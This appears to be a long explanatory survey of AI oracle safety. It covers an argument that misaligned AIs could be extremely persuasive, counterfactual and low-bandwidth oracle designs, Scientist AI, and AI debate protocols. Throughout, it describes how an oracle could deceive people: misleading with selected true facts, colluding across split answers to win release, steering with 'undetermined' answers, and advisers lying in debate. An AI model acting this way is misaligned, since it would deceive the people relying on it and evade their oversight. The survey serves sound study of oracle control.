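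Alex had concentrated on judging the moves and spent little effort working out who was lying. He could often see that a suggested move was good even when he wouldn't have thought of it himself, so he was able to win despite being wrong about whom to trust. But this depended on his ability to judge the moves, and his advisers were not enormously better than he was.

In a second game, the player was new to chess, so the skill gap was much wider, and he lost. Near the end, one of the liars told him to capture a piece. The honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder, but time was running out and the player made the capture immediately. Afterwards he said he was sure, correctly, that the adviser who had suggested it was a liar. The advisers could explain very little beyond the next move or two, so they argued about general strategy, which made it harder for the honest one to justify his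 suggestions. The player was also confused about chess notation, so the wider skill gap may not be the only reason he lost.

In a written puzzle from the same month as the first game, one person wrote the arguments of both an honest adviser and a lying one. A participant who questioned both at length ended up 75% confident in the liar and chose a move that turned a good position into a bad one.

These are a handful of informal games, and Zane organised only two of them. All the advisers were human, and everyone who took their advice knew in advance that some of it was deceptive. The strategy from Sobel's theory did partly work between ordinary people, since aphyer earned more trust than the honest adviser did, but the games don't show whether he could have used that trust to win.

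### The argument for extreme persuasion

Someone with a trusted oracle would have no such warning. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI tries to convince them that a loyal, longtime adviser is secretly working against them. The post assumes that the AI outperforms people at every job they could do remotely and is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, perhaps because a foreign government tampered with its training or because it is seeking power.

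The argument begins with the rewards for relying on the AI. In the story, the politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapsed. After that, the politician learned to listen when the AI disagreed. Checking everything an AI says also slows people down, so competition favours those who trust it.

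The next premise is that the AI affects most of what the politician sees. A chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately. A think tank publishes graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions were consistently wrong, and angry emails arrive from voters. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favor, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find. The case against the adviser seems to come from half a dozen independent sources, but all of them trace back in some way to the same AI.

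Six reports from an AI can justify very different conclusions depending on how they were produced. Suppose a politician initially sees a 5% chance that an adviser is disloyal, and each report is twice as likely if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent reports would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 77%. If five of them repeat the first, the odds only double, and the probability should rise to about 10%. If the AI would have produced all six whether or not the adviser was loyal, they should have no effect.

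The post then argues that corrections will have little effect. The AI may leave them out of its summaries or describe them uncharitably. Even if someone harmed by the lie tells the politician the truth in person, the politician may hear it as just one argument against many on the other side. The post cites as a precedent the tobacco executives who kept saying that smoking was safe. A rival AI might expose the lie, but the post says it wouldn't necessarily want to or be in a position to.

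Finally, the AI may not need to lie, because it can highlight some evidence and ignore the rest. The post says it doesn't justify this claim very strongly. The conspiracy experiments give the claim some support, since a model told to be accurate kept roughly two thirds of its persuasive effect in the cases where it argued for a conspiracy theory. If true statements are enough, a strategic adviser could mislead people while keeping its record of correct answers.

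The post's conclusion is more modest than its title suggests. The post doesn't claim that the AI could persuade people of far crazier things than the adviser's disloyalty, and suggests that the AI probably wouldn't need to.

The premises about reliance apply well to an oracle, but the premise about controlling information applies less well, because an oracle that only answers questions doesn't sort anyone's email. If the chief of staff, the think tank and the voters all consulted the same oracle, though, it could still shape what each of them told the politician. The case therefore gets stronger as more people use one oracle, and weaker if they have other ways of finding things out.

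### Advisers who know more than the people they advise

Governments already take advice from experts who know far more than they do and have their own biases. A defence expert may exaggerate military threats, and an epidemiologist may care more about infections than about schools. These experts have some influence over politicians but don't control them, and democracies have survived them. Critics of the argument for extreme persuasion can reasonably ask why AI advisers would be different.

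One answer is that a human expert usually advises a few people on one subject, and a politician also hears from others and decides how far to believe each. An AI might advise everyone in the politician's building on every subject, summarise the documents they read and help them weigh up experts who disagree. Comparing it with human experts is reassuring only while leaders still do most of that weighing themselves.

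Critics might accept this and still say that "persuasion" is the wrong word. If leaders defer to an AI because it is so competent, it doesn't need to be especially good at changing minds. The change in belief still counts as persuasion on a broad definition, but the distinction affects which remedies would help. For example, making the AI less eloquent would do little for a politician who had stopped trying to judge its advice.

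### Whether people are already near the limit

A different objection is that human persuaders may already be close to the best possible. People have always depended on winning over allies and mates, so evolution has had a long time to improve persuasion, while there was no comparable selection for skill at calculus. An AI might therefore become superhuman at mathematics long before it became superhuman at persuasion. After the first chess game, Aphyer similarly suggested that deceiving people in social games may be one of the last things at which AI overtakes us.

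This is plausible for charm or for reading a face, but other abilities also make a persuader effective. In the experiments with elite debaters, the AI's lead came mostly from writing much more in the same time. Evolution didn't prepare anyone to write that much that quickly, and no human adviser can talk privately with a million people and remember every conversation.

Even if there is a ceiling and AI systems end up only slightly above it, that slight advantage may be enough. Suppose nine committee members would each vote for a proposal with probability 50%, independently of one another. If an adviser can raise each member's probability to 60%, the chance of a majority rises from 50% to 73%. In an assembly of 101 people, the same change raises the chance of a majority from 50% to 98%.

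Defenders of this view also point out that Lenin and Napoleon gained control of countries with human powers of persuasion. An AI only as persuasive as they were could back many ambitious people at once, then concentrate on those who were doing well. It could also wait years for a crisis.

These examples are a biased sample, because we remember the few who succeeded and forget most of the people with similar ambitions who failed. Even Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity. Also, unlike software being probed by an attacker, voters and rival politicians often notice when someone is gaining power, and they organise against it.

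An oracle would also be limited by having to wait for questions and being unable to choose who asks them. If its listeners discover a lie, it may lose a reputation that took years to build, so a strategic oracle should be cautious about stating falsehoods. It has much less reason to be cautious about misleading people with true statements, because a failed attempt leaves its record of correct answers intact.

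## Oracle designs that remove the motive or the means to persuade

An oracle's correct answers, however many it gives, can't show what its goals are. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs in which those goals wouldn't matter much, because the oracle would gain nothing by influencing people or could say too little to influence them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke plan for a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, and release would bring it the largest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. If its operators always switched it off before anyone read its answer, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but also none to give a useful answer.

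### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Their counterfactual oracle gets around this by occasionally hiding an answer. Suppose a town asks how high its river will be on 1 June. The oracle gives a number, and one time in a hundred a random draw hides that number from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits until 1 June, reads the river gauge and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The other 99 times, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then does the town read the answer. In symbols,

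R = I_E × S(F, o)

where R is the reward, o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, S is the score for accuracy, and I_E equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle would earn nothing for an answer that persuaded the town to release it, because it is rewarded only for answers the town never reads. The chance of an erasure can be small, because lowering it reduces the expected reward for every answer in the same proportion and so doesn't change which answer is best.

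S has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle expects the highest score when it reports its true expectation. Suppose it thinks there is a 75% chance that the river will be at 2 metres and a 25% chance that it will be at 6, so its expectation is 3 metres. If the penalty is the square of the error, an answer of 3 has an expected penalty of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, while answers of 2 and 4 both have an expected penalty of 4. A badly chosen score can make an oracle's answers misleading even if it has no motive to mislead. If the penalty were just the size of the error, for example, the oracle would do best to answer 2, and the town would get no hint of the flood risk.

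### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

The design also changes how an oracle handles forecasts that affect their own outcome. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 99% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. A published forecast of 10% keeps them calm and one of 99% starts the rush, so either forecast would be accurate. An oracle whose reward depended on published forecasts would do better by starting the rush, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict. Under the squared penalty, its expected penalty would be 0.0099 with the forecast of 99% and 0.09 with the forecast of 10%. A counterfactual oracle would instead report the chance of failure if nobody sees its forecast, which is presumably 10%.

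Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on their 26 fictional companies, whose profits depend partly on the published forecast and range from 0 to 25 if nobody sees the forecast. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits, using only the cases in which nobody saw its answer. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits.

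A network that learned from published results would instead keep raising its forecast for the company on course for a profit of 6. Just by correcting its own errors, it would push up the company's actual profit, and its forecast would rise from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and so on until it settled at 10.5.

The experiment shows that a system can learn what would happen without its forecasts and ignore what happens with them. It doesn't test the claim about safety, because the network couldn't plan and no answer it could give would have released it. A simple formula also supplied the profits, so there was no real scoring system to tamper with.

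The forecast of 6 would also mislead an investor who took it as a prediction of the actual profit, although the oracle had done what its designers wanted. For other questions, the counterfactual answer is more useful. Suppose a flood has a 90% chance of killing somebody if the residents of a valley stay and a 1% chance if they leave, and they will leave only if the published figure is above 50%. No published forecast can be right, because any figure up to 50% keeps them at home, where the true chance is 90%, and any higher figure makes them leave, which lowers it to 1%. A counterfactual oracle would say 90%, which is what the residents need to know to decide whether to leave.

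### Which questions a hidden answer can settle

A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can score later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. A forecast for fifty years ahead could not be scored for fifty years, and the oracle needs many scored answers to learn from. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand scored answers would take about 100,000 questions. At that rate, one urgent flood warning in a hundred would also go unread.

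The town has to accept the loss when this happens. If it asks a second oracle the same question after an erasure, the first oracle can expect people to read the second answer, so it no longer has to predict a world without forecasts. In the company example, hiding answers would achieve nothing if people always kept asking until an answer got through, because every oracle would then do best to forecast 10.5.

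The design suits numbers much better than explanations. No gauge can measure whether an account of a dam's condition is fair, so an automatic judge would have to grade it, and the oracle would learn to write whatever the judge scored highly. If the judge were trained to imitate human approval, the highest-scoring account might be the most persuasive one. Even with numbers, Armstrong and O'Rourke have to assume that the oracle can't manipulate the scoring system.

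When the answer is a single number, the oracle can't pick out favourable facts, because the town has chosen what to ask about. It also can't volunteer anything, so a town that asks only about the river won't learn that its dam is cracked.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the oracle's means to persuade but doesn't remove its motive. People read every answer, but the oracle has to choose each one from a list that its designers consider safe. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". A longer list might include every message shorter than the shortest one the designers think could be dangerous.

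Because people see the results of each answer, they can reward the oracle for things that no automatic system could score. A funder could ask which of several research projects is the most promising, fund both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, and base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. But a funder who knew which project the oracle had recommended might judge it too kindly, so it would be better if the person comparing them didn't know.

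Self-fulfilling answers remain a problem. If the oracle names the stock that will rise most next week and investors rush to buy it, their buying makes the answer true. The design works best for questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle announces it, and worst when announcing an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

A short list of allowed answers limits how many different things an oracle can make people do, but not how much each of them matters. If a town will drain its reservoir when the oracle says "yes", that word is enough to leave it without water for the summer. An oracle that preferred this outcome to its reward for accuracy would say "yes" whatever the state of the dam. If the town asks instead whether the dam passed its last inspection, a truthful "yes" could still mislead it by concealing a crack the oracle knows about, and the short list gives the oracle an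 excuse for not mentioning the crack.

### Safe answers that add up to a dangerous one

The oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its current answer. If it optimized for later rewards too, it could give a series of answers that were individually harmless but dangerous together.

Splitting an answer between two oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, because there are only 32 of them and people can inspect each one. They want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Both halves are on the safe list, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If one combination would persuade people to release both oracles, each oracle has a reason to supply its half. They might not need to communicate if each could work out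 which combination the other would aim for.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before the second one starts. This works if half an answer means something by itself. For example, a dam might have 32 rows of 32 sensors, one of which is faulty. The first oracle can name the row, engineers can test it, and the second oracle can then name the sensor. Half of a persuasive sentence can't be tested this way.

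People could also undo the limit themselves. Somebody who wanted a computer program from a yes-or-no oracle could ask whether the program's first bit is a 1, then ask about the second bit, and so on. Eight thousand answers would spell out a program of a thousand characters.

### Resets, checkable answers and "undetermined"

In their 2012 article, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest resetting an oracle to an earlier state and asking it questions whose answers people can check.

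After a reset, an oracle can't remember which arguments worked on a particular engineer or what it planned to say next. But people in the town still remember its advice, and the oracle can infer some of what has happened since the reset from their questions, such as how to refill a reservoir that the town drained last week. A reset also leaves the oracle's goals unchanged, and an oracle that pursued the same goal in every conversation might make progress towards it without remembering the earlier ones.

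Anybody can check a formal proof or the prime factors of a number, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633. Factoring also leaves the oracle no choice about which correct answer to give, because a number has only one set of prime factors. A bridge design leaves it much more choice. If a thousand designs would pass every test the engineers can run, the oracle has about as much freedom as it would with a 10-bit message. It could use that freedom to favour one steel supplier or to include a weakness that the tests don't cover.

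The 2012 article warns that an oracle allowed to answer "undetermined" when it can't settle a question can steer people by giving that answer repeatedly. Suppose a town asks whether each of ten possible sites for a new dam is safe. An oracle that wanted the dam at the seventh site could call that one safe and answer "undetermined" for the other nine. Engineers might confirm that the seventh site was safe, but they would find it much harder to show that the oracle had known more about the others than it said.

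### A predictor without goals

Another approach is to train a system that never acquires a goal. The disinterested predictor described earlier belongs to a line of research called Scientist AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) presented the plan without equations in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, arguing that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could affect the world only by giving probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a proposed answer is to be true.

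With perfect training, each question would have one correct probability, so the system would have no choice about its answer, just as an oracle asked to factor a number has none. Real training would only approximate this, and the later work is mainly about the remaining errors.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also proposed asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. A counterfactual oracle answers much the same question, but this approach doesn't require anyone to hide answers. However, nobody can directly check a prediction about an imagined world, whereas erasing a counterfactual oracle's answer brings about the world it was asked about, so the operators can compare the prediction with what happens.

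The 2026 version can also predict what will happen if it publishes a particular forecast. Ordinary computer code around the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would stay true after publication:

q = Q(outcome, if the system publishes q)

Here q is the forecast and Q is the predictor's estimate. In the bank example, two forecasts would be accurate once published, 10% and 99%. The scaffold has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that makes harm less likely. The flood example has no such forecast, so the scaffold can publish the figure that comes closest to being true. That would be 50%, which is 40 points too low and keeps the residents at home. The counterfactual answer of 90% would serve them better, so somebody has to decide which kind of answer each question needs.

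A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The guardrail might not catch the mistake about the flood. If the residents would also stay at home without a forecast, publishing the 50% forecast adds no risk, so the guardrail allows it. Bengio and colleagues assume that giving no answer is the cautious option, and they acknowledge that cases where this is itself risky need a separate analysis.

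### Whether accuracy could turn into a goal

Training a system to be accurate might give it a reason to change the world. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might benefit from making the world more predictable. If an AI could choose between two self-fulfilling forecasts, its choice would determine what happened, as in the bank example.

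The proposed remedy is never to reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. The 2026 rules also forbid developers from choosing between versions of the predictor based on how well each version's answers turned out in use. Companies might find this rule hard to follow. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would be selecting predictors for their effects on people, even if the training code did not.

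Bengio and colleagues illustrate this neutrality with a simple game in which a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn. If a predictor publishes a chance of a step to the right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range fulfils itself. A predictor with a hidden goal could use this to steer the marker to a point five steps right of centre. A predictor that satisfied their symmetry condition couldn't, because it would have to treat left and right alike. If it gave a 40% chance of a step to the right from three steps right of centre, it would have to give a 40% chance of a step to the left from three steps left of centre. But it could still steer the marker to the centre, because doing so treats both sides alike. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition rules out some hidden goals and permits others.

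Their safety theorem covers the imperfect predictors that real training would produce:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how inaccurate they are. C is the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny, using the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users through 100 risky messages each, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make them all.

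They say this figure is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the case for a tiny R depends heavily on the mistakes not having a common cause. If one blind spot, such as treating flattery as harmless, produced all 10,000 mistakes, and 1% of predictors had it, the share would be 1%. In practice, nobody can calculate C or R directly. Tests could show that R is too large, but they couldn't by themselves prove that it is small.

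The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, which is a serious gap for an oracle that people consult about rare and important decisions. If a town asks once whether its dam can stay full, and the predictor honestly but mistakenly gives a 99% chance that it can, that single error could flood the valley.

A disinterested predictor also doesn't prevent misunderstandings that come from the question. If the town asks only about the foundations, it learns nothing about the wall from a correct answer of 99%. The predictor can return a short list of statements that support its estimate, but this is again a selection from everything it could have said. It would choose those statements to improve the estimate, not to persuade the reader, so they should be less slanted than an advocate's, but a town could still be wrong to treat them as complete.

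### From predictor to agent

The plan has changed since 2025 because, as Bengio concedes, people want AI systems that act. In an April 2026 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, he described a predictor that would first screen the actions of other companies' agents, which requires only an estimate of how likely each action is to cause harm. The next step would be to build an agent from the predictor. This agent would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and use those estimates to decide what to do. Bengio says similar mathematics can give the agent the same kind of guarantee.

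Someone could use the same method to persuade people, even if the predictor always answered honestly. If a construction company wanted the town to keep its reservoir full, it could write a thousand messages, ask the predictor how likely each one was to convince the town, and send the best. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed tailored propaganda among the possible misuses, and proposed having another copy of the system check questions and answers for harm. They added that technical measures can't deal with such risks without laws and international agreements. *AI Safety* (2026) also recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls over the whole system.

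Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop it, has raised about $35 million in donations, but a version on the scale of the leading commercial models would cost billions. Wiblin reports that critics doubt it would be as sound in practice as in theory, and fear it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio told him that the leading companies were too focused on competing to try a different method, but also that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. The paper that Bengio and colleagues released that summer gives the mathematics only for the predictor, and leaves the safety of agents built from it to later work.

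## Setting advisers against each other

The counterfactual oracle and Scientist AI are attempts to build an adviser with no reason to persuade anyone. Another approach accepts that advisers may have such reasons and, roughly as courts do, consults two with opposite aims, so that each has a motive to expose what the other hides.

### When rivals reveal everything

Suppose one oracle wants a town's reservoir kept full and another wants it drained. Both know the same ten facts about the dam, of which six suggest it is safe and four suggest it isn't. The first oracle shows the six and the second shows the other four, so the town sees all ten and doesn't need to work out how either oracle chose which facts to show.

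The same reasoning covers less tidy cases. If the town is about to make a decision it wouldn't make with all the facts, the mistake helps one oracle and hurts the other. The oracle it hurts can correct the mistake by revealing all the facts.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between advisers brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated listener who knows the subject and the advisers' aims may not need competition, because such a listener already treats a single adviser's silence as evidence against that adviser's case. A listener without those advantages needs help, and competition alone is not generally enough. But if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, even an unsophisticated listener can learn the truth.

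Two oracles that are opposed on one question may be allied on another. If both want the town to buy them faster computers, neither will mention that the present ones are adequate, even if they disagree about the reservoir. Suppose the town thinks there is a 20% chance that the dam's east wall is cracked, and knows that both oracles have inspected it. If the oracles are certain to have opposing aims, silence from both means there is no crack. If there is a 10% chance that both want to hide a crack, their silence leaves a 2.4% chance that one exists. If there is a 50% chance that both want to hide it, their silence leaves an 11% chance.

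Shared ignorance is just as damaging. If neither oracle has data on the east wall, the town won't hear about the crack even if both disclose everything they know. The town also won't hear about it if only the oracle that wants a full reservoir has the data. Two copies of one system, trained on the same material, would probably have many of the same gaps in their knowledge.

The oracles also need to be able to present all the facts. If each may present only three facts, the town will see three on each side whether the full record is split 50 to 50 or 97 to 3.

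### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using this kind of rivalry to train AI systems. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. The rules make their interests opposed, since one system's win is the other's loss. Nobody assigns them sides, and both may give the same answer. They improve by playing against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did at chess, and once trained they can answer questions without debating.

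In one of the paper's examples, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear about the beaches or the weather. If both debaters are good enough, each picks the most damaging reply, so one short exchange represents all the arguments they could have had.

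The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to tell whether this holds in a particular setting. If it does, a debater who lies will usually lose, and training should make both debaters honest.

A weak judge could settle a question far beyond their own ability by listening to two debaters. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. Bob asks her how many are in the lower half. Whatever she answers, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then has to split that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, this method extends to every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that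 includes finding perfect play in many board games.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a small test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It had been trained on random pixels and did not account for anyone choosing them. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. It did better when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing three pixels each. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though a picture counted as a win for the liar if any of the nine false labels would have succeeded. This result depended heavily on making the liar commit to a false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

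A debate needs to end on evidence that can't be faked, such as a pixel. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Two oracles arguing over the dam's steel anchors would likewise settle nothing unless an engineer could test an anchor.

They also worry that a judge may cling to a false belief whatever the debaters say, and that a powerful system might manipulate the judge through text, as in the gatekeeper games. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough for this, and that the other debater could win by exposing the attempt. They think the other debater could also win by exposing an attempt to tamper with the scoring so that both debaters win forever. Both dangers still make them uneasy. If the tampering worked, the two debaters would no longer be rivals. Two oracles that both cared more about leaving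 their boxes than about winning would be in much the same position without any tampering.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In the prime number example, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted. The 2018 analysis makes this possible by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) object in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater might need exponentially many steps of computation, which no real system could carry out.

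With realistic limits, a liar can exploit this by building an argument so large that nobody can locate the mistake in it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice multiplies two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and claims that the result is prime. Bob can quickly find out that she is lying by running a standard test. But Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. To show which claim is false, Bob would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. He picks a range, she divides it further, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor, so the judge sees Alice proved right.

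Here it is easy to know that Alice is lying but practically impossible to refute her under the rules. She doesn't need to know where her own argument fails. The problem also arose unplanned in earlier trials of debate. An oracle could do the same with a thousand-step calculation that a dam is safe, if one step was wrong and a rival oracle could only guess which. The rival would challenge the faulty step, on average, in one debate out of a thousand.

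The 2023 paper's remedy is to make debaters write out a complete argument that a human could check in full. For instance, a system that wrote a computer program would have to document how and why every part of the program worked. This gives up much of debate's appeal, which was that it required examining only one small part of an argument that nobody had time to write out.

### Rewarding accurate doubt

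*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's job. Bob, the critic, only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the error.

Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She divides that claim in turn, and they continue until they reach something a human can judge directly. Alice earns points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she doesn't.

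Suppose Alice has hidden one false step among a thousand, by dividing her claim into ten parts, each part into ten, and each of those into ten again. Bob is sure that one step is false but has no idea which, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step at random and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.001 points when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. On average she gains nothing:

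0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

Hiding the flaw from both of them therefore no longer helps her. Bob can also give her main claim a probability near zero, and she then loses most of the points available at the start.

Even if Alice is telling the truth, Bob may be tempted to give her claim a low probability. He must then also doubt some parts of the claim, or his probabilities will be inconsistent. In each round, Alice picks his worst estimate to examine in the next, until the human's judgement shows that he was wrong. The points at stake grow each round, so Bob loses more by being caught late than he gained earlier.

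This fails for an honest argument in which all thousand steps are necessary. Bob can again give each step a 99.9% chance of being true and insist that one of them is false. Each estimate is only 0.001 too low, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the one in which Alice had hidden a flaw, so it rejects both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success only for arguments that are stable, meaning that

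chance the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

for some fairly small number ρ. They give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug support it, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being flawed, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For the thousand-step chain ρ is 1,000, and tiny doubts about each step can add up to certainty that the conclusion is false.

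They prove two things. If Alice can answer every smaller claim and has a stable argument, telling the truth earns her a certain minimum score on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might adopt, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power than hers that holds her average score below that minimum if she often lies. Only the first result needs stability. A dishonest prover therefore can't gain by making an unstable argument, but an honest one may lose a true case. (An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem false. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

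The second result shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would produce one. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice. The limit on his size also rises steeply with the number of parts in each round. Dividing claims into ten parts, as above, multiplies the limit by about a billion, so real debates would have to use far fewer parts.

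The guarantees also hold on average over many questions, and they assume debaters that care about their scores. A strategic adviser might wait to tell one valuable lie and accept a slightly lower average score for it. The proofs assume the human's final judgement is correct, so they don't cover mistakes people make consistently.

### How little the judge has to read

Another limit on debate is the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how many bits of a debate a judge must look at to reach the right verdict. (A bit is a single yes-or-no item.)

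Suppose the answer to a question comes from a computation with about a million simple steps. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob names one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge needs 20 bits to read which step he means, then checks its result and its inputs, which takes three more. In general,

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question. A computation a thousand times longer would add only about ten bits. If the answer depends on every part of the question, the judge can't do much better, even by choosing at random what to check.

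The debaters in these theorems have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error. The result covers only how much work it takes to check an error once somebody has pointed to it, so it doesn't address the obfuscated arguments problem, where it's uncertain whether anybody can find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate would still reduce the work of checking if the debaters had realistic limits. It also isn't clear what would count as a single step in an argument about whether a law is fair.

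They also leave open whether adding a third debater would ever reduce the judge's work. Presumably a third debater would at least do no harm.

### Two advisers or three

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) presents a model in which adding a third adviser can turn a procedure that always finds the truth into one that never does.

A judge has to choose between two answers, and several superintelligent advisers know which is right. The advisers state their answers one after another, each having heard the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge has to accept their answer. If they disagree, every adviser presents one piece of evidence for its answer in each of many rounds, and the judge then picks the answer that seems more likely.

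The judge has selection neglect and gives each piece of evidence full weight. Evidence for the true answer is slightly stronger, but not enough to make up for having fewer advisers. With enough rounds, the answer with more advisers therefore wins, and the true answer wins if both sides have the same number.

Each adviser mainly wants the judge to pick it. When several have backed the winning answer, the judge picks one of them at random. The advisers also have a very slight preference for the judge to be wrong. Suppose being picked is worth 1 point and a correct verdict costs every adviser 0.01 points. The last adviser to speak then faces these choices:

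| Number of advisers | Answers already given | Last adviser's expected score if it tells the truth | Expected score if it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | True | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| 2 | False | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Both true | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| 3 | One true, one false | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Both false | 0 | 0.33 |

With two advisers, the second does better by telling the truth, whatever the first has said. If the first lied, the second can win outright by telling the truth instead of sharing a tie. The first foresees that a lie would lose, so it tells the truth too.

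With three advisers there can't be a tie. If the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome and will share the win with one other adviser either way. Its options then differ only by the hundredth of a point, so it lies. The second adviser can foresee this. If the first has told the truth, the second can lie, wait for the third to join it and score 0.50, which beats the 0.32 it would get from three truthful answers. The first adviser realises that it will lose to the other two if it tells the truth, so all three lie.

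Sornwanee proves that the pattern continues. Under these conditions, the advisers all tell the truth when their number is even and all give the false answer when it is odd. If the false answer is slightly easier to support and the advisers slightly prefer the judge to be right, the pattern reverses.

The outcome depends on the evidence when the number of advisers is even, because the evidence determines which answer wins a tie, but on what the advisers want the judge to believe when the number is odd. A town choosing how many oracles to consult would need to know whether it could rely on the evidence or on the oracles' preferences. Often it couldn't tell, because people consult oracles about questions whose evidence they can't assess, and they can't see the oracles' preferences.

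The unanimity is also misleading. Three advisers who agree look like strong confirmation, but their agreement means there is no debate and nobody presents evidence. A judge who understood the game could work out that the other answer was right, but the rules don't allow that choice. If they did, the advisers would have a reason to change what they said.

The reversal depends on several specific assumptions, most importantly that the judge counts more evidence for an answer when more advisers back it. If the judge heard the same amount of evidence for each answer, however many advisers backed it, the true answer would win whenever anyone offered it, and all three advisers would tell the truth. The same would happen if a piece of evidence for the truth were more than twice as strong as one for the falsehood, because one truthful adviser could then beat two liars.

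The order of speaking also matters. If the three advisers answered at the same time, three truthful answers would still be stable, since anyone who lied alone would lose. But three false answers would be stable too, and the model would give no basis for expecting one outcome over the other. The advisers must also reason perfectly about one another and know that the others do.

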